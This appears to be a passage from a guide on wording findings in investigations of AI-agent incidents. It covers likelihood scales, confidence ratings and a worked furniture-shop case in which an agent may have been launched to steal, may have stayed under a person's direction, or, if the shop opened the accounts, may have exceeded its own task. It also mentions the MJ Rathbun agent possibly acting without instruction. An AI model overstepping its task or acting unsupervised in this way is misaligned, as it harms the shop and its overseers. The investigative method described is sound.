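An investigator who writes "probably abandoned" has made the same guesses as the table without showing them. The table lets a colleague disagree with one figure and see how that changes the result. Shambaugh similarly put the odds at 75% that the MJ Rathbun agent had acted without instruction and gave his reasons, so a reader who distrusts the operator's personality file can lower the figure.

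Investigators can also use numbers to see which conclusions depend on a guess. In the stolen-identity version of the furniture case, the starting odds were 2.25 to 1 that a person was directing the agent rather than having launched it and left. If they had been 5 to 1, the two explanations would have ended up about equally likely, so the choice between them depends heavily on the starting odds. Their combined probability would still have been above 90%, so investigators can be much surer that someone launched the agent to steal.

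For this reason, the arithmetic is worth doing even with rough inputs. Investigators should try several values for each doubtful figure and keep the exact percentages in the working papers, not the headline.

### How to word the finding

A finding needs to state separately how likely the conclusion is and how good the evidence for it is. Investigators may be very sure that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but think a suspect is 80% likely to be guilty based on only one log file.

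ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules that the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets for intelligence agencies, and the UK guidance both tie words to ranges of probability:

| US term | US range | Nearest UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
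| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% or more |

The scales are similar but not identical, so a report should name the one it uses. The US rules do not apply to purely law enforcement information, though police could use the same terms.

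Both governments treat confidence separately from likelihood. UK analysts rate confidence high, moderate or low after considering their information, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex or changeable the situation is. The US rules forbid putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. *Confidence assessment*, from the security company Sophos, says that high confidence generally means few gaps, few assumptions and a low potential for deception. An investigation missing 70% of its login records would be unlikely to meet that standard.

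Governments don't always follow this advice when they publicly accuse someone. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official public political attribution of cyber operations* found that the states it studied mentioned technical evidence only occasionally and gave levels of confidence or likelihood in only a few instances.

A finding should also list the records that investigators could not get. The Diamond Model treats an empty field as a gap to fill, and readers should be able to see which fields are still empty. Under the US rules, analysts should also state any assumption their argument depends on, explain what follows if it is wrong, and say what new evidence would change their judgement.

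For the furniture case, if the shop's bank confirmed the identity theft, the finding might read:

A person probably launched this agent to steal and was probably no longer directing it during the three weeks after the theft, though it is possible that someone still was. Confidence in this judgement is low because about 70% of the server's login records are missing, the model provider has deleted the prompts, and investigators have not checked whether anyone sent instructions through a chat app. The finding assumes that a thief opened the accounts without the shop's knowledge. If the shop opened them, its own agent very likely exceeded its task. The evidence does not identify the thief. A withdrawal from the wallet to an exchange, or a recovered message correcting the agent, would make it more likely that a person is still in control.

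The last paragraph gives investigators something to watch for. If the $9,000 moved to an exchange the following week, and such a withdrawal were ten times as likely with a person directing the agent as under any other explanation, the probability that someone was in charge would rise from 29% to about 81%. The investigators would have to reverse their finding, and could ask the exchange for a name.
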